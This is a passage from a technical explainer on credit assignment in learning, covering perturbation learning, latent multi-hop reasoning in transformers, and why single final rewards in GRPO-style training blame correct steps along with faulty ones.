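All three methods learned at the same speed when Werfel and colleagues gave them the same, very small learning rate. An individual update might be almost entirely noise, but small random steps in irrelevant directions barely affect the error, while the steps along the gradient add up. The perturbation methods are slow because they have to take small steps, whereas direct gradient descent can take larger ones. In a simulation of a network with a hidden layer and ten units per layer, all three methods again learned at the same speed at a low rate. At ten times that rate, weight perturbation failed to reach a low error, and at a hundred times that rate, node perturbation failed too.

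### When weight perturbation does better

These results seem to favor node perturbation whenever there are more weights than units, but the analysis assumed that each trial lasted one time step and that every weight mattered. *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation* (Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer, 2022) relaxed both assumptions. In its main setting, a linear network receives the same sequence of inputs on every trial, must produce a set sequence of outputs, and gets one score at the end.

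Node perturbation needs new random numbers at every time step because a unit's sum changes over time. With 10 outputs and 100 steps, that makes 1,000 random numbers per trial. Weight perturbation can keep one set of changes for the whole trial because the weights stay the same. It also changes the output only in ways that some setting of the weights could produce. In node perturbation, some of the noise creates output patterns that the network could never learn to produce, and the resulting changes in the score don't help it learn.

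In this setting, weight perturbation and node perturbation learned equally fast. If the inputs contain only 50 independent patterns over the 100 steps, weight perturbation ends with about half the residual error of node perturbation. The number of weights the task depends on determines how fast weight perturbation learns, and this number can be far smaller than the total in the network.

The advantage disappears when each trial covers only part of the task. Weight perturbation then randomly changes weights that the trial didn't test, which can damage what the network had learned about other parts. Node perturbation doesn't change those weights, because their inputs were zero. If it takes five trials to cover the whole task, weight perturbation learns about five times more slowly than node perturbation. Werfel and colleagues' setting is an extreme case, since one random example tests only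 a tiny part of what the network has to learn.

Züge and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. In one task, a version of exclusive-or spread over time, a network of 200 connected units received two pulses in turn and had to report whether they came from different sources. Weight perturbation and node perturbation both typically reached perfect accuracy within 2,000 trials. The researchers also trained a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This network had 79,510 weights but only 110 units to perturb, which should have heavily favoured node perturbation. With batches of 1,000 images and one score per batch, weight perturbation reached about 92% accuracy and node perturbation about 86%. With one image per batch, weight perturbation fell to 69%, while node perturbation stayed at about 86%. Ordinary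 gradient descent reached between 95% and 98%, depending on the batch size.

### Larger networks and longer training

Weight perturbation's 92% accuracy on MNIST came after 50,000 updates, so it was unclear whether more training would raise it. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports experiments from a 2023 master's thesis that trained a network of the same shape for up to 450,000 updates. The network reached 96.8% with batches of 4,000 images and 97.0% with batches of 10,000, compared with a best of 97.5–98% for backpropagation. Most of the earlier gap with backpropagation had therefore come from too little training and too much noise.

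With batches of 4,000, however, that many updates take 30,000 passes through the training images. In ten passes, backpropagation reached 97.4% and weight perturbation 90.2%. Weight perturbation did worse in deeper networks, reaching only 73.1% in ten passes with five hidden layers. In a longer run with batches of 4,000, the deep network improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or averaging over several perturbations made the deep networks more stable, but they still did worse than backpropagation.

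Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology got a more favourable result. They want to train analog hardware that can't easily run backpropagation, because it would have to send signals backwards through the circuit, store each unit's activity and compute the slope of f. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) simulated perturbation learning in image-recognition networks of many sizes, the largest with more than a million weights. The networks were trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories.

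They measured how many perturbations it took to estimate the gradient accurately. As the theory predicts, this number grew in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation, and to the square root of the number of weights for node perturbation. They also measured how many perturbations it took to reach 80% accuracy on the task. That number varied by less than a factor of ten, while the number of weights varied by more than a factor of a thousand. The networks updated their weights after every perturbation, so they never had an accurate gradient, only a direction that was slightly downhill.

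This is consistent with Werfel and colleagues, who described their own setting as a kind of worst case and expected better scaling when a problem effectively has fewer dimensions than the network has weights. Adding weights to a network doesn't make pictures of clothing harder to tell apart. Raising the number of categories, however, sharply increased training time.

On a network of about 255,000 weights, weight perturbation and node perturbation both matched backpropagation's final accuracy of 91.6%. Oripov and colleagues conclude that the same holds above a million weights, but the curves they show for their largest networks stop at 80% accuracy, which is much easier to reach. Node perturbation was ten times faster than weight perturbation at reaching 50% accuracy but only about twice as fast at reaching 80%. Its advantage was limited from the start because these networks reuse the same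 weights at many positions in the image. In a network of a million weights, for example, the first layer had 480 weights and 37,632 unit activities to perturb. Both methods also needed far more steps than backpropagation. Oripov and colleagues argue that fast hardware could make up for this, since a billion perturbations would take about 16 minutes at a million per second.

Dalm and colleagues tested harder image tasks, where the gap is wider. They cite earlier work by Hiratani and colleagues, which found that node perturbation needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation and often becomes unstable. Dalm and colleagues tried to improve it by removing correlations between the inputs to each layer. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, it is hard to tell which of them deserves the credit for a change in the error. These are the best test accuracies on CIFAR-10,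 a set of small colour photographs in ten categories:

| Method | No hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Node perturbation | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| Node perturbation, correlations removed | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Backpropagation | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| Backpropagation, correlations removed | 40.9% | 54.3% |

Without a hidden layer, all four methods perform about equally well. Adding three hidden layers of 1,024 units each improves backpropagation by 12 percentage points but worsens plain node perturbation by 6. The larger network has about 5 million weights. It can represent more, but learning requires estimating what each hidden unit contributed, and a single number per trial isn't enough for that at this training length. Perturbing one layer at a time, with correlations removed, raises node perturbation's result with three hidden layers to 46.3%, but requires a separate noisy forward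 pass for each layer.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, a six-layer network learned almost nothing from one noise sample per update. Its test accuracy was about 2%, compared with 14.5% for backpropagation. With 100 samples per layer for each update, the layer-by-layer version reached 13.4%, so better averaging closed most of the gap. But this required about 600 noisy forward passes per update, while backpropagation uses one forward pass and one backward pass.

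### Why brains probably don't run standard backpropagation

Neuroscientists have a version of the same problem. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, can follow only a local learning rule, but Bredenberg and Savin point out that the obvious ways to calculate a gradient aren't local, even for very simple networks.

In the flour example, the push on w₁ is error × w₂ × x, so adjusting the first connection requires the strength of the second. To do this, brains would need a feedback path with the same weights as the forward path, and *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* describes copying them across as "likely impossible biologically". Werfel and colleagues list further difficulties: synapses would have to carry signals both ways, neurons would have to treat forward and backward signals differently, and learning a sequence of actions would require running the activity backwards in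 time.

These objections apply to the standard algorithm, but a brain may be able to approximate it. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* itself presents two mechanisms that let a feedback path learn suitable weights without copying them. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues write in *Backpropagation and the brain* that recent findings in neuroscience and the success of artificial networks have revived interest in whether the cortex does something similar.

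Perturbation learning is easier to reconcile with biology because only a general signal of success or failure has to reach every synapse. Synapses also change at random, about as much as they change from neural activity, and Züge and colleagues suggest that these random changes could serve as the perturbations. Each synapse would still need some trace of its recent changes or inputs when the reward arrived.

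## Reasoning carried out inside one forward pass

A language model that must answer without writing any steps has a hidden intermediate result, much like the flour network. The standard test is a two-hop question, such as "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" The first hop leads from the book to Mary Shelley, and the second from Shelley to London. Shelley is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and the bridge fact is that she wrote *Frankenstein*.

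Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates these states by using attention to copy information from the states of earlier tokens, then running a small network on each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

In the simplest account, a model answers the *Frankenstein* question in this order:

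1. Early layers combine the tokens of the question and recognise the book.
2. Somewhat later layers retrieve the author, so that a hidden state near the title now represents Mary Shelley.
3. Later layers carry this information to the final token and look up the birthplace.
4. The last layers turn the result into a high probability for "London".

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a 32-layer model first represents Mary Shelley in layer 20. Only the last 12 layers can then look up where she was born. If the model can do that lookup only in its early layers, it will succeed when a question names Shelley and fail when the question only describes her. A model can therefore store both facts needed for a two-hop question and still answer it wrong.

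### Detecting the bridge

One way to look for the bridge is the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. If "Shelley" gets a high probability, the state contains the bridge. Patchscopes instead copies the hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. The hidden state being tested replaces the placeholder's, and if the model then describes Mary Shelley, that state probably represented her.

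Both tools show that information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test that, researchers change the state and see how the answer changes. For example, if they replace the Shelley state with one for Victor Hugo and the answer changes from London to Besançon, where Hugo was born, the model was using the bridge.

### Known facts that don't combine

Liu and colleagues tested two small models on questions with two to four hops and also asked about each fact separately. For 2,508 questions, Llama 3-8B gave every necessary fact correctly when asked separately, but it answered only 1,214 of the full questions correctly. It failed on 41% of two-hop questions and 59% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. In some failures, the entities needed for later hops were hard to find in the early layers. In others, the answer appeared in the later layers but never became dominant. When the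 model got one of the separate facts wrong, the first bridge entity was often missing.

A model can also work out the bridge, the intermediate answer, with too few layers left to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers.

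Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied a third failure, in which the bridge appears on time but the later layers can't use it. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, plus 273,600 two-hop examples built from 38,000 of those facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared only as single facts. The table shows how well this model and a modified network, described below, answered new two-hop questions.

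| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop training | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own, even though it had learned the fact. The logit lens showed that the bridge had usually formed by layer 5. But for a single-fact question, the answer had also formed by layer 5, so the upper layers only had to convert it into a token. Zhang and colleagues could predict this conversion almost perfectly with a simple linear formula. The upper layers hadn't learned to look up those 2,000 facts because they had never needed to.

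Extra training on the upper layers, with the same facts supplied as hidden states, substantially improved the results. A looped network, which sends hidden states through the same four layers twice, also worked. On the second pass, the layers can apply a lookup they learned for words in the question to a bridge entity that formed on the first pass. In the standard network, the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 had almost no similarity to the same entity's state at layer 1 (−0.003, where 1 means the same direction). In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81. The benefit was smaller with natural-language facts and a Llama-style network, which scored 74% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and 62% when both were.

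### Answers that appear before the bridge

Much of the earlier evidence that models resolve earlier hops in earlier layers came from two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions with longer chains that the models had answered correctly, and found that the order could reverse. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each entity became readable, with the first bridge measured at the last token of the question's subject and the answer at the last token of the question.

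| Model | Hops | First bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions, Llama's answer became readable before the first bridge. On three-hop questions, the answer became readable after the first bridge but before the second, which became readable only at layer 7.4. GPT-J's averages don't show the answer becoming readable before the first bridge, though GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

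Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many associated entities at once, with varying probabilities, and that attention in the later layers selects among them. The wording of a long question may point the model to a likely answer before it has worked through the chain. Disrupting early-layer activity hurt GPT-J's answers more at the last few tokens than at the subject, while the reverse held for the stronger Llama model. This suggests that weaker models rely more on early associations. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger ones. If it does, a wrong answer may not have a single faulty hop, because the model may not have followed a single chain.

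### Measuring how many hops a model can do

An early association can also inflate test scores. *Frankenstein* and London appear together in many texts, so a model might answer "London" without identifying Shelley. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by teaching models invented facts. Models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, since a real fact may already have served as a second hop during training.

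In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models chain facts given in the prompt with how well they chain facts from memory. They tested 15 open models of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters with written reasoning switched off. One part of the benchmark used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. For the memory test, they kept only chains whose individual facts the model knew. For the prompt test, they replaced real names with invented ones and added 16 decoy chains, so that the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

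The three models reported in most detail, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered all the two-hop questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37–64% of them from memory. At four or more hops, accuracy from memory was at most 12%. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 99% of three-hop questions correctly, 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. Independent mistakes with the same chance of success at each hop can't explain this drop, because 99% at three hops would then imply 98% at six. The results look more like a limit on how many steps fit into one pass.

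When the prompt contained the facts under their real names, so that models could use both sources, accuracy at six hops was 36–71%, higher than with either source alone.

The other part of the benchmark used random networks of 50–60 labelled points, which the prompt described as a list of connections. The same three models named a direct neighbour of the starting point 99–100% of the time, but they named a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. A typical network has about 8 points at that distance, so a random guess would succeed about 14% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain because each point has several neighbours, and the model has to exclude points that are also directly connected to the starting point.

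Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested an even simpler task on models trained from scratch on one to two trillion tokens. The prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asks for Bob's birth year. When a similar test stated the birth year directly, every model found it at least 99% of the time. When models had to combine two facts, all of them scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. A model that works out the answer a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise would get the same score. The 8-billion-parameter transformers lost most of this advantage when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences.

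These models had only undergone pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may do better. Still, the result shows that models learn this skill slowly from ordinary text, even though a 32-layer network has enough layers for two lookups and the prompt contains all the information it needs. Allen-Zhu summarizes the problem as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything" and recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining.

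### Frontier models and looped layers

The strongest models do much better than older ones at answering multi-hop questions without a written chain of thought. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine natural facts in unusual ways, such as which element has an atomic number equal to a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

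OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, it answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. For a small, informal test in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 harder questions, most of which relied on the model's own knowledge, and ran each at least 20 times. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

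One set of questions shows where a hidden chain breaks down. The longest version asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to the airport of a capital city, which lies on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace. Subramani then replaced parts of the description with their answers:

| Starting point named in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
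|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm (Einstein's birthplace) | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Naming Ulm removed most of Astra's errors, although Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born. The extra hop probably left too little capacity for the rest of the chain. If so, the errors came from the length of the chain rather than from any particular fact. The difference between naming Ulm and naming the Danube is too small to interpret with 50 runs each. The method also requires the experimenter to already know the correct intermediate answers.

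Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped transformers. Subramani suspects that looping accounts for much of the improvement, because going through the early layers a second time gives the model another chance to retrieve facts. Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports that mechanism in small networks. But Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not looping. The machine-learning researcher Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. No one has published a comparison of Astra trained with and without looping, so looping's contribution is unknown. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until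 models' reasoning became completely opaque.

### Hidden computation over filler tokens

A model can also do more reasoning without writing it out if the prompt contains meaningless filler tokens between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. In Greenblatt's tests, including the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that 500 filler tokens raised Astra's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 77% to about 89%.

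Filler tokens add no layers, but each has its own hidden state, so the model gets more places to work in parallel. Brauer and colleagues studied this in two large open models, using questions with clear intermediate results. These are their results without filler and with it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find the last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
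| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

One question in the addition task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The logit lens typically showed the first number in the early filler tokens, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. The hidden states therefore showed that the error was in the addition rather than the recall, which couldn't be determined from the wrong answer alone.

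To check that the model was using these states, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the filler states from the first question into the second. This typically raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. They also built a decoder that lists the tokens most strongly present in the filler states and has a second language model identify the intermediate values from them. It recovered 82–94% of the values without access to the correct ones. The tasks had short, nameable intermediate results, which a long argument may not have.

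### What a wrong answer teaches

Training on final answers gives the learner none of this information. As with the A-B-C plan, a wrong answer doesn't show which hop failed. If each of the two hops succeeded 80% of the time, a wrong answer would mean only about a 56% chance that the first had failed.

If the training data supply the correct answer, "London", backpropagation adjusts the weights according to their influence on the output, as it did in the flour network. That may improve the author lookup, the birthplace lookup, or a direct association between *Frankenstein* and London. The direct association answers this question but won't help with another author's birthplace. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the upper layers trained on hundreds of thousands of correct two-hop answers but learned to look up only the facts that had served as second hops.

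### Parity and supervised intermediate results

Parity is a much harder case. The learner sees 100 random bits and must say whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of 50 positions is odd. Exclusive-or is the same task with two bits. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a learner that has found 49 of the 50 positions is still right only half the time and scores no better than one that guesses.

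The gradient is almost as uninformative. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the correct answer for a subset S is the product of its bits, χ_S(x). If f(x) is the network's output and g(x) is the slope of that output with respect to one weight, the average gradient of half the squared error is

E[(f(x) − χ_S(x)) g(x)]

Only the term E[χ_S(x) g(x)] depends on the hidden subset. The answers for different subsets are uncorrelated, which limits the sum of these terms over all subsets:

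Σ_S E[χ_S(x) g(x)]² ≤ E[g(x)²]

One hundred positions have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. For a typical subset, the informative part of the gradient is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁵ times the typical size of g. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, so rounding errors alone would hide the informative part.

Suppose the training data also include the running parity, which is the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on. The first step requires finding the right pair of bits among 4,950. Each later step combines the previous result with one new bit, for which there are fewer than 100 candidates. This splits the task into 49 small exclusive-or problems, each with its own target.

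*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a general version of this result. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, can efficiently learn a task made up of subtasks by gradient descent if the training data include the intermediate results. The number of subtasks must grow at most polynomially with input size, and each subtask must be simple and depend on only a fixed number of earlier results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the analysis to a one-layer transformer, which can learn parity in a single gradient update when given the correct intermediate parities at every step.

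The intermediate results have to be close enough together. One extra label halfway through, giving the parity of 25 of the relevant bits, would still leave about 10²³ possible subsets for the first half. Someone also has to know the correct intermediate results, and these are often unknown for a new problem.

The hardness result has conditions of its own:

- **The hidden subset must be large.** With only three relevant bits out of 100, there are 161,700 possible subsets, which is a manageable number.
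- **The inputs must be close to evenly random.** If 95% of the bits were 0 and ten were relevant, a relevant bit would match the answer 69% of the time and an irrelevant one 66%. A learner could use that difference to pick out the relevant positions one by one.
- **The learner must rely on gradients or similar averages.** Without errors in the data, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a standard method for solving such equations finds the subset from little more than 100 examples.

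Two-hop questions are much easier to learn from final answers than parity, because a model that gets better at identifying authors will usually answer more questions correctly even if its birthplace lookup doesn't improve. Zhang and colleagues' network did learn to combine facts from final answers, within the limits of its training examples. Filler tokens fit the theory more closely. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which small transformers learned to compute over filler tokens only when their training included worked steps suited to parallel computation. Large models now benefit from filler without such training, though it is unclear which part of their ordinary training taught them to use it.

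Kim and Suzuki also considered a model that has to generate its own intermediate parities during training, without seeing the correct ones at each step. It could still learn efficiently if the training procedure added data that let it check whether those steps were sound.

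## What one reward says about a written chain

When a model writes out its steps, nobody has to recover them from hidden states. But if the only feedback is a single reward at the end, the learner has no indication of which steps to change.

Suppose a chain has ten steps, each step is independently right with probability 0.95, and any error spoils the answer. The chain succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After a failure, the probability that a particular step was wrong is

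0.05 / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 0.05 / 0.401 ≈ 12.5%

A failed chain therefore contains about 1.25 wrong steps and 8.75 right ones on average, so penalizing all ten steps penalizes seven right ones for every wrong one. The ratio worsens as chains get longer. With 100 steps that are each right 99.5% of the time, the chain succeeds about 61% of the time, but after a failure each step has only a 1.3% chance of being wrong.

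Identifying the faulty step among ten equally likely candidates takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and here it carries 0.97 because success is somewhat more likely than failure. The reward shows only whether the chain contains an error, so after a failure the learner still needs 3.3 bits to find the faulty step.

Now suppose one of the ten steps is right only 70% of the time, and the learner knows which one. The chain succeeds 44% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the weak step was wrong is 0.3 / 0.559, or 54%, compared with 9% for each of the other nine. A learner that checks the weak step first therefore finds an error more than half the time, up from one time in eight before. The reward after a failure is 0 in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing how reliable each step is. The planner in the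 A-B-C example also had this knowledge.

### Group-relative training

A common way to train language models on final answers is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works like this:

1. Sample several attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem.
2. Give each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
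3. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get its advantage.
4. Apply that advantage to every token in the attempt, which makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Here is an invented group of four attempts at a ten-step problem, with an average reward of 0.25:

| Attempt | First wrong step | Reward | Advantage of every step |
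|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | 8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | 10 | 0 | −0.25 |

Of the 30 steps in the three failed attempts, 3 are faulty, 9 come after a faulty step, and 18 are correct steps that come before one. GRPO discourages all 30 equally. Attempt D was right until its last line, but its first nine steps are discouraged as much as the steps in attempt C, which went wrong almost immediately.

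The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives +1.73 and −0.58 here. This doesn't change the ratios within a group, but it gives more weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explore More, Drift Less* that a lone success among n attempts gets an advantage of √(n − 1). With 32 attempts that is about 5.6, so one lucky attempt can dominate the update.

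With a single final reward, every token gets the same blame whether the whole output is treated as one action, as in *RAPID*, or each token is treated as a separate action. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows why the two descriptions give exactly the same update. If each token is a separate action, the policy gradient multiplies each token's term by the total reward from that token onward, and that total is the same for every token when the only reward comes at the end.

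Rewards for individual steps would reduce noise, because the update for a later step could leave out the rewards for earlier steps, which the later step can't have affected. Jang also explains why noise can be so severe in long outputs. The variance of the update contains one term for each of the T tokens and one for each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tokens. An output of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length.

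### Correct steps in failed attempts

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked at where failed attempts at mathematics problems first go wrong. They split each attempt into steps at line breaks and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the first mistake. More than 60% of the first mistakes came after the 50th step, so in most failed attempts, penalizing every step equally discourages at least 50 steps in which Gemini found no mistake. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that failed attempts are on average 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones, so failures make up a large share of the training text.

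In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different training methods locate errors in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. All the failed attempts ran to the limit of 30 steps. A separate language model read each one and marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. Zhu and colleagues then ranked the steps by how heavily each method had penalised them.

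Under GRPO, the top-ranked step was within one step of the marked error in 15% of 48 failed attempts, compared with 10% for a random ranking. GRPO blames every step equally, but the runs also included a small separate penalty for invalid commands, which sometimes fell on the marked error. A refinement called GiGPO compares the results of attempts that passed through the same situation. Its blame varies from step to step, but its largest penalty came a median of five steps after the marked error. The marks are uncertain. When the judge labelled 48 attempts a second time, its two labels were within one step of each other in 75% of cases.

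Uniform credit also rewards mistakes in attempts that succeed. This can't happen in the ten-step example, where any error spoils the answer, but in many real tasks an attempt can succeed despite errors. A model that searches the wrong cupboard can still find the cup later. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the errors in 2,880 ALFWorld attempts, and checked that each quotation it gave as evidence appeared in the step it cited. GPT-5.6 Sol listed an average of 3.4 errors in successful attempts and 5.1 in failed ones. The check doesn't prove that every listed error was real, but the difference is much smaller than rewards of 1 and 0 would suggest.

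### Groups with identical outcomes

If every attempt in a group fails, the average reward is 0 and every advantage is 0. If every attempt succeeds, the average is 1 and every advantage is again 0. In both cases the final rewards provide no training signal, though the attempts may differ greatly in how they went wrong or how efficiently they succeeded. This would have happened in the example above if attempt A had failed, even though D was one line away from the answer.

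For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives the following chances of a useful group:

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

Useful groups are rare both when a problem is too hard and when the model has nearly mastered it. At the start of training on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups contained no success. In Zhu and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, with eight attempts per group, 59–64% of groups had identical outcomes, and GRPO got a usable signal from only 41% of groups in the run they analysed. As the model improved during another of their runs, which used their own method, groups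 with no success fell from 46% to 6% of the total, while groups with no failure, which are also uninformative, rose from 12% to 70%.

Pu and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken this shortage of useful groups for a limit of outcome rewards. Earlier work on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks done by writing code, found that training on the hardest tasks did harm. Some researchers therefore dropped those tasks, and others added rewards for partial progress. Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks, gave a reward only when an attempt passed every test, and sampled more attempts per task. To choose the group size, they estimated the base model's success rate on those tasks and applied the formula above. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the base model and used each batch of attempts for only one update.

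Their 14-billion-parameter model completed 86.9% of tasks on AppWorld's standard test and 67.6% on its harder one. It improved on its base model by more than 50 percentage points and reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by 16.6 points.

This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can train long chains of actions without any step-level scores. But the rarer success is, the larger the group has to be. An 80% chance of a useful group takes about 32 attempts when the success rate is 5%, and about 1,600 when it is 0.1%. Even with larger groups, GRPO still gives every action token in an attempt the same advantage.

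### What averaging recovers

The blame that falls on correct steps partly cancels out across attempts. Suppose all four attempts in the example begin with the same correct step. That step gets +0.75 from A and −0.25 from each of the other three, which adds up to zero. Now suppose that at step 3, A, B and D write the same correct line and C writes a wrong one. The correct line gets 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25, and the wrong one gets −0.25. The four attempts together push the model away from C's mistake, even though the mistake can't be located from any single attempt's advantage.

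The same thing happens on average in the chain with ten equally reliable steps. Take a baseline of 0.6, so that every step gets +0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure. If a particular step is right, the other nine are all right 63% of the time, and the step's average push is

0.63 × 0.4 − 0.37 × 0.6 ≈ +0.03

If the step is wrong, the chain always fails and the push is −0.6. The average push has the correct sign whether the step is right or wrong, as expected from Williams's derivation of the policy gradient. But the push on a correct step is noisy, typically differing from its average by about 0.48, which is sixteen times the average. It therefore takes about 256 attempts to reduce the typical error of the average to 0.03.

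In a real chain, the exact same line may never appear that often, so the averaging has to happen across different lines that share weights. The model then learns, for example, to check signs when it moves a term across an equation. How well this works depends on how similarly the network represents similar steps.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give a more favourable theoretical result. In their simplified language model, a version of policy gradient with no step-level credit is close to the best possible method for learning from final rewards, as long as the base model already produces the right sequence reasonably often. A cleverer way of computing advantages couldn't do much better in the worst case, because the rewards don't contain the missing information.

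### Inferring step rewards from totals

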